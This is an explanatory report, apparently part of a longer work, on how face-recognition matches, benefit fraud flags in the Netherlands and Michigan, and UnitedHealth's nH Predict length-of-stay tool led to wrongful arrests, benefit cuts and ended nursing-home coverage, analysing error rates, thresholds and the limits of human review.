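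It is too early to tell whether Detroit's settlement has worked. The complaint lists three wrongful arrests by Detroit police after face searches: Michael Oliver in July 2019, Williams in January 2020, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. It lists none since the settlement. But three arrests in the five years before the settlement is 0.6 a year, and at that rate there would be about a 30% chance of none in two years even if nothing had changed. The public also might well not know yet about a wrongful arrest made in 2025.

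Detroit police have also reportedly run fewer searches in recent years, which makes the result even harder to interpret. If officers search half as often and check matches no better than before, wrongful arrests should still fall by about half. The new rules may also have reduced the number of searches. A detective with a blurry picture and no other evidence could previously run a search, arrange a line-up and ask for a warrant. The rules no longer allow this, so he may reasonably not bother to search. That would protect innocent people, but it would also leave some culprits unidentified.

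Detroit could tell the two apart by publishing what happened to each lead, including how many leads officers investigated and then rejected. If officers check more carefully, they should reject a larger share of leads because of new evidence, or at least a smaller share of charges should later collapse. Detroit would also need to count searches that other agencies run for it, because a department's own log would show a fall in use if its officers moved their searches elsewhere. Officers in Austin and San Francisco, where local rules banned the technology, got neighbouring forces to search for them, much as Fargo got its match from West Fargo.

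### What the Kentucky ruling decided

Detroit's rules came from a settlement and apply only there. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered what the US Constitution requires of every police force. Police in Florence had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

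Kilmer asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to dismiss the suit. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith refused, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

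The second point may matter more because it concerns what police tell the judge who signs the warrant, which is also at issue in Lipps's suit.

But the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so nobody has yet established what Kilmer did or left out. Other federal judges do not have to follow a district court's decision, and an appeals court could reverse it. Above all, Meredith did not have to settle what counts as corroboration. If a detective's comparison of two photographs counts, the ruling will change very little, since nearly every detective looks at the photographs. The Post had found that Florence police made four arrests on face matches without independent evidence. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor, defended the officers' judgment: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods."

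Courts have also been more lenient toward police when there was a line-up. In Woodruff's case, the ACLU (2024) argued in a brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. The judge nonetheless ruled for the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, in August 2025 (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). According to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*, the judge found that the arresting officer had been unaware of the flawed face recognition. An officer who knows less about the technology may thus be safer from a lawsuit, which could discourage departments from training their detectives.

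### A 93% match, 300 miles away

The Dillon case gives an idea of what a "full picture" might contain. What follows is his side's account, which no court has tested.

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer photographed the security footage with his phone, apparently from a computer screen, and the investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures to nearby agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and replied with what O'Connell recorded as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search returned or their scores.

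O'Connell did go on to investigate. He telephoned Dillon the same day, arranged a line-up for the restaurant's manager, and asked for a search of licence plate readers. The manager said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. In July 2024, after six months in which the file records no activity, he applied for a warrant. The complaint compares what he knew with what he swore:

| What O'Connell knew or had access to | What the warrant application said |
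|---|---|
| Plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after | Nothing |
| The manager had called the man a "regular customer" | Nothing |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Nothing |
| Dillon had denied ever visiting the town and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing about the call |
| The pictures were dim, low in resolution and taken at an angle | "A 93% match on facial features" |
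| His department's policy treats results strictly as investigative leads | Nothing |
| The manager had been busy and had not seen or heard everything the man did | She had given a description similar to the victim's |
| She saw the photographs one at a time and then all six together | The line-up was "sequential" |

Some of these omissions are less serious than others. The plate search is weak evidence of innocence, because Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car or on roads without plate readers. A suspect's denial is also weak evidence. The manager may have been a better witness than she appears in the complaint, since she had seen the man several times before.

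But her familiarity with the suspect should have ended the case. She recognised him as a regular, and Dillon lived several hours' drive away. Unless he made that drive often, she could not be right about both the photograph and the customer. A judge who had read both facts would have had an obvious reason to question the identification. The application instead described Dillon as the man the sergeant had also identified by face recognition, as if the line-up and the search were separate pieces of evidence.

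The investigator had collected evidence against his own theory and, if the complaint is right, left it out. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, similarly arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 despite DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. A rule that requires independent evidence for the match might not help in such cases unless the officer also has to disclose the evidence against the match.

Sheriff's deputies arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville," one of them told him. He spent a night in jail, pledged his truck to pay for bail, and lost about a month's work in his best season. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October. His photograph apparently remains in the database, so later searches may return it again.

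As in Fargo, the agencies referred questions to one another. Jacksonville Beach police said that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, whose own sergeant had sent the 93% match, said of an officer who offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office." The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the state's main face database, said that results "are never 'matches'".

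Jacksonville Beach's written policy required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search, but did not explain how to make that determination. O'Connell could have thought the line-up met the requirement.

### Britain's threshold

The American disputes are mostly about what officers do after a match. In Britain, police and the government have also disagreed over the threshold, which determines how many matches there are.

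British forces can search the Police National Database, which includes millions of photographs of people taken into custody, with a program from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of that program, published in December 2025, measured a false positive identification rate. This is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nevertheless return at least one candidate above the threshold. At one of the lower thresholds, the rates differed enormously:

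| Person in the probe image | False positive identification rate | Per 10,000 searches for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

A program can produce this pattern even if its settings don't refer to ethnicity. If it is worse at telling Black women apart, it will give higher scores to photos of two different Black women, and more of those pairs will pass a fixed threshold. The same score is then weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white man. An officer who sees only that a candidate passed the threshold cannot know this.

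Police could set a different threshold for each group, but someone would first have to classify every face by ethnicity and sex, and the police would be openly treating people differently on those grounds. Raising the threshold for everyone is simpler and reduces the absolute gap between groups, but it also removes correct matches.

According to The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a non-profit newsroom, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory that the system was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

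Police had more than convenience at stake when they objected to the higher threshold, because most of the leads they lost were probably correct. If the laboratory's rates held for real searches, only about 5.5 in 100 searches would return a false candidate, even if every search were for a Black person who was not in the database. At the lower threshold, 56 in 100 searches returned at least one candidate, so most of those results should have included the right person. On the same assumption, police lost at least 36 correct results for every 100 searches when the threshold was raised. The assumption is generous, because security footage is often much worse than test photographs and the forces may have used a different setting from the one in the table, but they still had a serious complaint.

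The council could also have kept the lower threshold and banned arrests without independent evidence, as Detroit did. This would have preserved most of the benefit with less harm. A low threshold is defensible if officers only make discreet inquiries, even for the groups with the highest error rates. But if officers arrest candidates who look right to them, those groups will bear most of the wrongful arrests. The Home Office has since said it has bought a new program, in which testers found no statistically significant bias. That would reduce the unfairness, but the program would still produce some false leads for every group.

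### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a face search matched him to footage of the burglar. Choudhury, who is of South Asian heritage, spent nearly ten hours in custody. He told The Guardian that he had never been to Milton Keynes and that the man in the footage looked much younger than him.

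The force replied in its defence that officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the match. A person had looked at the pictures, but the same kind of check failed in Fargo.

English law also requires fewer people to review a match before an arrest. An officer can arrest without a warrant on reasonable suspicion if the arrest is necessary, so no prosecutor or judge had to review Choudhury's case first. He was released the next day, whereas Lipps spent more than five months in jail even though a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed her case. Single cases cannot show which system makes more mistakes, but these suggest that the speed of release matters at least as much as how many people approve an arrest.

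One case also cannot show that the threshold was to blame. Police have not published Choudhury's score, which might have been above the higher threshold too.

### What police gain

The police case for face recognition is strongest when investigators have no other leads. The guard in St. Louis had a brain injury and could not describe his attackers, and the detective had already visited homeless shelters and studied hours of poor footage. Without a name, an investigation like that usually stops, and the attackers remain free to hurt someone else. An officer who checks a wrong lead and discards it loses an hour or two of work.

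Miami's 2,500 searches contributed to more than 50 convictions, though the department says it used the software in some of those investigations for other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts. In an assault case in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, a Clearview AI search returned a photograph of the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon of a Black man, but the company says the first two results were both of the attacker, who later pleaded guilty. An absurd candidate far down the list does little harm if the investigator is careful with the ones at the top.

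Police also credit the technology with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The investigation has produced more than 1,200 convictions. Federal agents also had phone location data and the suspects' own social media posts, the kind of evidence the Post could not find in the files of 15 departments.

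## The Netherlands and Michigan: Fraud Flags That Stopped Benefits

Police with only a face match are supposed to look for other evidence before making an arrest. Benefits agencies often ask the person they suspect to supply the evidence instead. If the person doesn't respond, the agency can stop payments and demand money back without going to a judge. Agencies in the Netherlands and Michigan did this to tens of thousands of people who had committed no fraud. Dutch officials reviewed every application their software flagged, while Michigan's software decided most fraud cases without human review.

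### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to use, and works out the exact amount afterwards. Parents may have to pay some of the money back even if they estimate carefully, and fraudsters can collect it before anyone checks. Around 2013 it emerged that a gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

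In April 2013 the tax authority's benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, began using a "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains that staff trained the model on thousands of old applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so that it learned which features were more common among the incorrect ones. They later retrained it on newer cases, including some the model had selected, so the weight of each feature changed over time.

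Every month, before the payments went out, the model gave each pending application or change a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% were below 0.2. The features for childcare included the family's income, its benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance from home to the nursery. A small parental contribution often raised the score substantially, and the poorest families pay the smallest contributions.

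Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. How far down the list they went depended on how many staff were free, as at the fraud office with time for 500 investigations. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a batch of the 100 highest scores. But it also quotes the tax agency's claim that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus some lower scores. While it was in use, the model picked about 26,000 childcare applications, or some 325 a month.

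One of the features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. Officials included the feature because of the Bulgarian fraud, and because in their experience foreigners made more mistakes on the forms. Nobody could reach the top of the list through nationality alone, and the model gave the feature less and less weight until staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The data protection authority nevertheless found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners need lawful residence to qualify for the benefit, but the model had a feature for being foreign and none for lawful residence. Another feature was how long the applicant had held a Dutch citizen number. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that this was also linked to nationality.

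The official who received a file saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. Hiding the score kept officials from deferring to it, but they worked in a supervision team and presumably knew that a file had reached them because it looked risky. Without knowing why it looked risky, they could not test whether the reason was a good one. If the model had given a high score because a nursery was 30 kilometres from home, a parent might have explained in one sentence that it was next to her office, but the official did not know to ask. Officials instead checked the application against all the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong.

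### From an unanswered letter to a full repayment

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that being selected for a check immediately suspended a person's benefits. According to the ministry, only new applicants got nothing until the check was over, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for any increase.

Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases that the model picked. This rate is weaker evidence that the model detected fraud or error than it may seem, because the hits included people who had not replied to a request for information or had replied incompletely. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reviewed a sample of files, including 100 childcare applications that the model had picked and officials had then stopped. Officials had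 written to 92 of these applicants for information, and 88 had sent no reply or an incomplete one. Officials sent a reminder to 6 of the 88.

The law required officials to send a reminder and wait until its deadline had passed before stopping a benefit. In some of its procedures, the agency issued the reminder and the stop together. The ministry has also admitted that the agency lost some documents or failed to record them properly, so a few of the 88 may have replied in full.

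An unanswered letter does not show that an application was wrong. But if officials recorded these cases as incorrect, as seems likely, the model would have learned to select more people like those who had not answered. Staff also trained it on some randomly chosen applications, which would have helped it learn about people it had never selected, unless officials judged the random cases in the same way.

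The size of the repayments came from the agency's strict reading of the law, not from the model. Until the end of 2019, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a shortfall in the parents' own contribution could cost a family its whole benefit. For example, if a poor family had childcare costs of €12,000, the state would pay 96%, or €11,520, and the parents would owe the other €480. If they paid only €400, they would have to repay the full €11,520, which is 144 times the €80 shortfall. Because the poorest families received the largest benefits, they also had to repay the most.

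According to Amnesty International, officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. Under a second rule, if such a parent had to repay more than €3,000, the agency by default added a finding of "intent or gross negligence", without checking whether the parent had shown either. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments. The agency had adopted the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

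Among the applications the model selected, officials applied the finding to 3,085 of about 26,000 for childcare benefits (12%), but to only 612 of about 67,000 for rent benefits (0.9%). Differences in honesty between parents and tenants are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap, which suggests that the finding had little to do with anyone's intentions. Dienst Toeslagen itself says the automatic rule may explain the gap, since childcare debts were larger.

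Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The agency had promised that recovered money would cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible.

### How much of the harm came from the model

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation.

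The algorithm probably never selected an application from most of the victims, although the affair has since become a standard example of a harmful algorithm. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for either benefit, the compensation office had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. The office had recognised at least 19,000 victims in total by then, so the algorithm had selected at most about 29% of them.

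The 2024 file study gives another reason to doubt that the model did most of the damage. Dienst Toeslagen compared the childcare applications that the model had picked with others that officials checked simply because the benefit was large. It sampled 100 of each for every possible result of the check, then counted how many of the applicants were recognised victims:

| Result of the check | Victims per 100 picked by the model | Victims per 100 picked for a large benefit |
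|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 35 | 45 |
| Cut by 45% or more | 27 | 34 |
| Cut by less than 45% | 26 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 26 | 22 |
| Raised | 32 | 24 |

With samples this small, differences of ten or so could be due to chance. But the people whose benefit rose after the model's check included about as many victims as those whose benefit was stopped by officials. A check that raised a family's benefit can hardly have ruined the family, so most of these victims must have been harmed by some other check, perhaps in another year.

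Some of those other checks began because an official suspected a whole group. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Judges also let the strict repayments continue, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. The parliamentary committee blamed lawmakers, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority.

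Dienst Toeslagen concludes from this that there is no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly than others. Two outside professors supervised the study, and its conclusion seems right, but it only compares harsh checks with other harsh checks. If a family would not have been checked with a lower score, all the harsh treatment it received was due to its score. The study also did not examine whether any of the model's selections were justified.

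The model also flagged a disproportionate number of single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality, a problem that its accuracy would not reveal. It sent officials first to low-income families, who had the most to lose from a wrong decision under the all-or-nothing rule and who also had the least money to fall back on. An agency that took the harm from its mistakes seriously would have wanted more evidence before it cut these families' benefits.

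The agency also added the scores to files on suspected fraud, and used them to choose addresses for inspection and in an investigation connected with terrorist financing. Staff had built the model to find applications with mistakes, but a fraud investigator could easily take a high score as a sign of dishonesty. In 2023, the accounting firm PwC found that sharing the scores with outside partners had not led directly to cuts in benefits, but indirect effects are much harder to trace.

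The agency permanently shut down the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. By the end of 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefits, on the reasonable ground that nobody can read every application. NL Times reports that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. A halt would prevent discrimination from such profiling, but officials who pick files by hand can discriminate too, as the Ghanaian investigation shows.

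### Michigan's averaged wages

Michigan's system was simpler and left much more to the computer. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with other records, such as the wages their employers had reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud.

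Many of the mismatches arose because the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claim unemployment benefits by the week, so the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no wages. Her employer correctly reports $6,500. Spread over 13 weeks, this becomes $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of her claim.

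A class action alleges that MiDAS then sent questions to claimants' online accounts and decided against people who had never seen the questions (complaint summarised in Associated Press, 2017). Many had no reason to look, since people who have found a new job do not usually log in to an unemployment website. People who don't open their accounts won't answer whether or not they committed fraud, so their failure to answer is not evidence of fraud.

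The penalties, up to four times the alleged overpayment, were the highest in the country. The state collected them by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Officials would not explain how the errors had happened. Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal records pointed to problems with data from the 30-year-old mainframe that MiDAS had replaced, and that the agency would neither confirm nor deny those problems.

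In 2016 the state's auditor found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them of fraud, FOX 17 (2016) reported. By then the agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. MiDAS stayed in use, and years later the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still complaining that it could not change its systems quickly. In November 2022 it had chosen a contractor to replace MiDAS.

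### What 85% and 44% can show

The best-known number about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time, as in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It comes from the first part of the state's re-examination, in which reviewers reversed 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings, according to Michigan Building Trades, a union newspaper. The final count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is less extreme for the computer and includes the cases in which staff had taken part:

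| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first part of the review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have owed the original sum, but not a penalty of several times that amount, and they should not have had a fraud finding against them.

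The review can't show that human involvement cut the error rate from 85% to 44%, because the cases were not randomly assigned to the two routes. The computer may have referred cases to an investigator when they were more complicated or had more evidence.

The review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it left out the most informative cases, the flags that investigators examined and correctly dismissed. Suppose the flags sent to investigators were as bad as the others, with 850 false ones in every 1,000. If investigators upheld all 150 true flags, they must also have upheld about 118 false ones for 44% of their findings to be wrong. They would then have rejected 732 of the 850 false flags, or 86%. But if only 44% of the flags they received were false, they could have approved every one and produced the same error rate. The published figures are consistent with both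 possibilities. To distinguish them, the state would need to know how many flags investigators rejected, or to assign similar flags to the two routes at random, as researchers can in experiments with civil servants.

What the review does show is that putting an investigator in the process was not enough. Nearly half of the findings that staff had worked on did not survive a second look, and the agency's interim figures help to explain why. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement, of which reviewers had reversed 6,872:

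| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| Reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision, and nobody had used it | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment at all | 5% |
| An appeals office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who followed this practice would have confirmed the same false mismatch as the computer, however carefully they worked. Without the cases that reviewers reversed for this reason, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. So most of the errors in this group came from a bad rule that both the staff and the software used, and more reviewers applying that rule would not have caught them.

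Some of the reversed fraud findings may have been right. When a finding rested on averaged wages, reviewers reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and the agency notes that it was often hard to persuade employers to provide one. Missing information therefore counted in the claimant's favour in 2017, rather than against the claimant as it had in 2014. The 85% and the 44% reflect both this default and what claimants had done, so they are not exact error rates. The original findings were still unjustified, since an agency that cannot show in which weeks a person worked has no basis for calling that person a fraud.

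### Who has to prove what

It is reasonable to ask people to prove that they qualify for a benefit. Claimants know where they worked and who looked after their children, and they usually have the papers. If the agency had to establish all of this itself, it would pay everyone late. The problem arises when an agency has already paid and then treats a failure to prove entitlement as proof of fraud. By then, the claimant may have thrown away the payslips and may not know what the accusation is. In Michigan, even the agency often failed to get weekly pay records from employers, and a worker laid off by the same firm was unlikely to do better.

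Protesting on time did not always prevent a seizure. Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency notified him in December 2014 that he had been ineligible, had misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested on its website before the deadline. The agency passed the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. In September it reviewed the information he had submitted, concluded that he had been eligible all along, and declared its notices void. If his protest had paused collection until someone read it, the agency would not have taken his refund.

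Teddy Broe, who sued with him, missed the deadline because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used. The agency charged him more than $8,000 and took his tax refunds. It at first rejected his appeal as too late, but reversed itself in November 2015.

Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from this period, about 7%, and the state later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. In the Netherlands, the model's 93,000 selections led to only 3,700 formal objections from families. Yet of the 67 people in the Dutch childcare sample who objected or asked for a revision, 46 got what they wanted. In both places, an agency would have been wrong to take the small number of complaints as a sign of accuracy.

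Michigan's appeals were also slow. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016), though it had started growing before the state began using MiDAS. In January 2017, with both sides' agreement, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each one.

Bauserman's own lawsuit took more than eight years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without due process. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, so the court did not have to decide whether the allegations were true. The state then settled for $20 million, shared among about 3,000 people, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024 (Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's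 Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is under $7,000 each on average. The third lead plaintiff, Karl Williams, had already lost his claim because he filed it more than six months after the agency first took his money.

Meanwhile, the Michigan fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and lawmakers took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Not all of this money came from MiDAS, and in many of the reversed cases the agency had never collected anything. But neither Michigan nor the Dutch tax authority had a financial reason to look for its own false positives.

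Australia shifted the burden of proof in much the same way, on a larger scale. In 2015 the government began a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year. A student who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore seemed to have earned money while on benefits. Officials had previously asked employers for the missing details, but now recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs that had ended years before. If they could not, the government calculated the debt from the average. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that an average alone could not prove a debt, and the next year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair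 nor legal".

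## US Health Insurers: Predictions That Ended Coverage

Michigan and Australia used averages to estimate people's past earnings. Some US health insurers have used them to predict when an elderly patient will be ready to leave a nursing home, and have stopped paying at about that time. The best-known program is naviHealth's nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and that doctors decide what to cover, but former employees say managers expected them to treat its predictions as deadlines.

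### How an average became an end date

The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. In the Advantage version, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare would, but it usually makes more money when members use less care. Stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, are expensive. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days and pays an average of about $16,000 per stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

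Ross and Herman (2023) described nH Predict in a series for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon. The program finds similar people among 6 million past patients and produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth to manage such stays, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

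Even an accurate average is a poor date to end coverage, because some patients need care for longer. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 21, 28 and 40 days of care. Their average is 17, so a program that predicts 17 days for each of them is right on average. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, seven patients lose nothing, but the three who recover most slowly lose a total of 38 days of care.

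The length of past stays is also a doubtful measure of what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in medical algorithms at Berkeley, told STAT that people leave nursing homes for reasons such as running out of money or having poor insurance. If naviHealth's database comes to include stays that insurers cut short, later predictions could become even shorter, much as the Dutch model may have learned from unanswered letters. The company has not disclosed enough about its data to show whether this happens, and has published no study of the program's accuracy.

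### A 1% target

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that naviHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, then narrowed the margin to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a manager's patients as a group, so if the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay just under 101 days. All ten could get the care they needed within that limit if the short stays offset the long ones.

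But 1% is a very small margin for something as variable as recovery. Suppose a case manager handles 500 patients a year, the program predicts 17 days for each, and the predictions are right on average but typically off by 10 days for any one person. A manager who gives every patient exactly the right amount of care will still miss the target by chance about 35% of the time. To be 90% sure of meeting it, she has to get patients out about 0.4 days too early on average, and the obvious way to do that is to shorten the longest stays.

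naviHealth told STAT that the target was one of several measures of performance, that missing it only prompted a closer look, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. The former case managers remember it differently. One of them, Amber Lynch, says naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, which included the length-of-stay target and deadlines for paperwork.

Case managers could recommend more care or a denial, but one of naviHealth's physicians made the final decision. This is a sensible safeguard in principle, since STAT reported no length-of-stay target for the physicians. Ending coverage was still the default, because case managers had to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. For cases where a nursing home objected that a patient was not safe to leave, a training document suggested pointing to the program's comparison with similar patients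 and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?"

Staff complained in 2021 that physicians were overruling them even when patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file. A physician may read the whole file and still rightly agree with the prediction, but the summary alone doesn't show whether a patient is typical or the one who needs 40 days.

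### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, the families of two dead members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, and they want to represent other members in a class action.

The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's own documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend on what it means for a physician to make a decision, and it does not depend directly on how accurate nH Predict is. If a physician signed every denial, UnitedHealth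 can argue that it kept its promise, and the families will need evidence that the signatures were a formality.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations and pay records for the staff who made care recommendations, but it does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. UnitedHealth objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions, and the court left that dispute for later.

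The families' lawsuit against UnitedHealth was still unresolved in September 2026. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). UnitedHealth filed an amended answer on 4 September, and the families' expert evidence in support of a class action was due ten days later.

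### The denials nobody appealed

The lawsuit's most quoted allegation is that more than 90% of the denials are reversed on appeal, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials are appealed and about 18 are reversed. Many people have repeated the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it doesn't show how many of the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed were wrong.

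Better figures now exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a facility in the first place. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). A companion report covers two more intensive kinds of care. The last two columns follow from the inspector general's figures:

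| Type of facility | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Reversed, as share of all denials | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13% | 69% |
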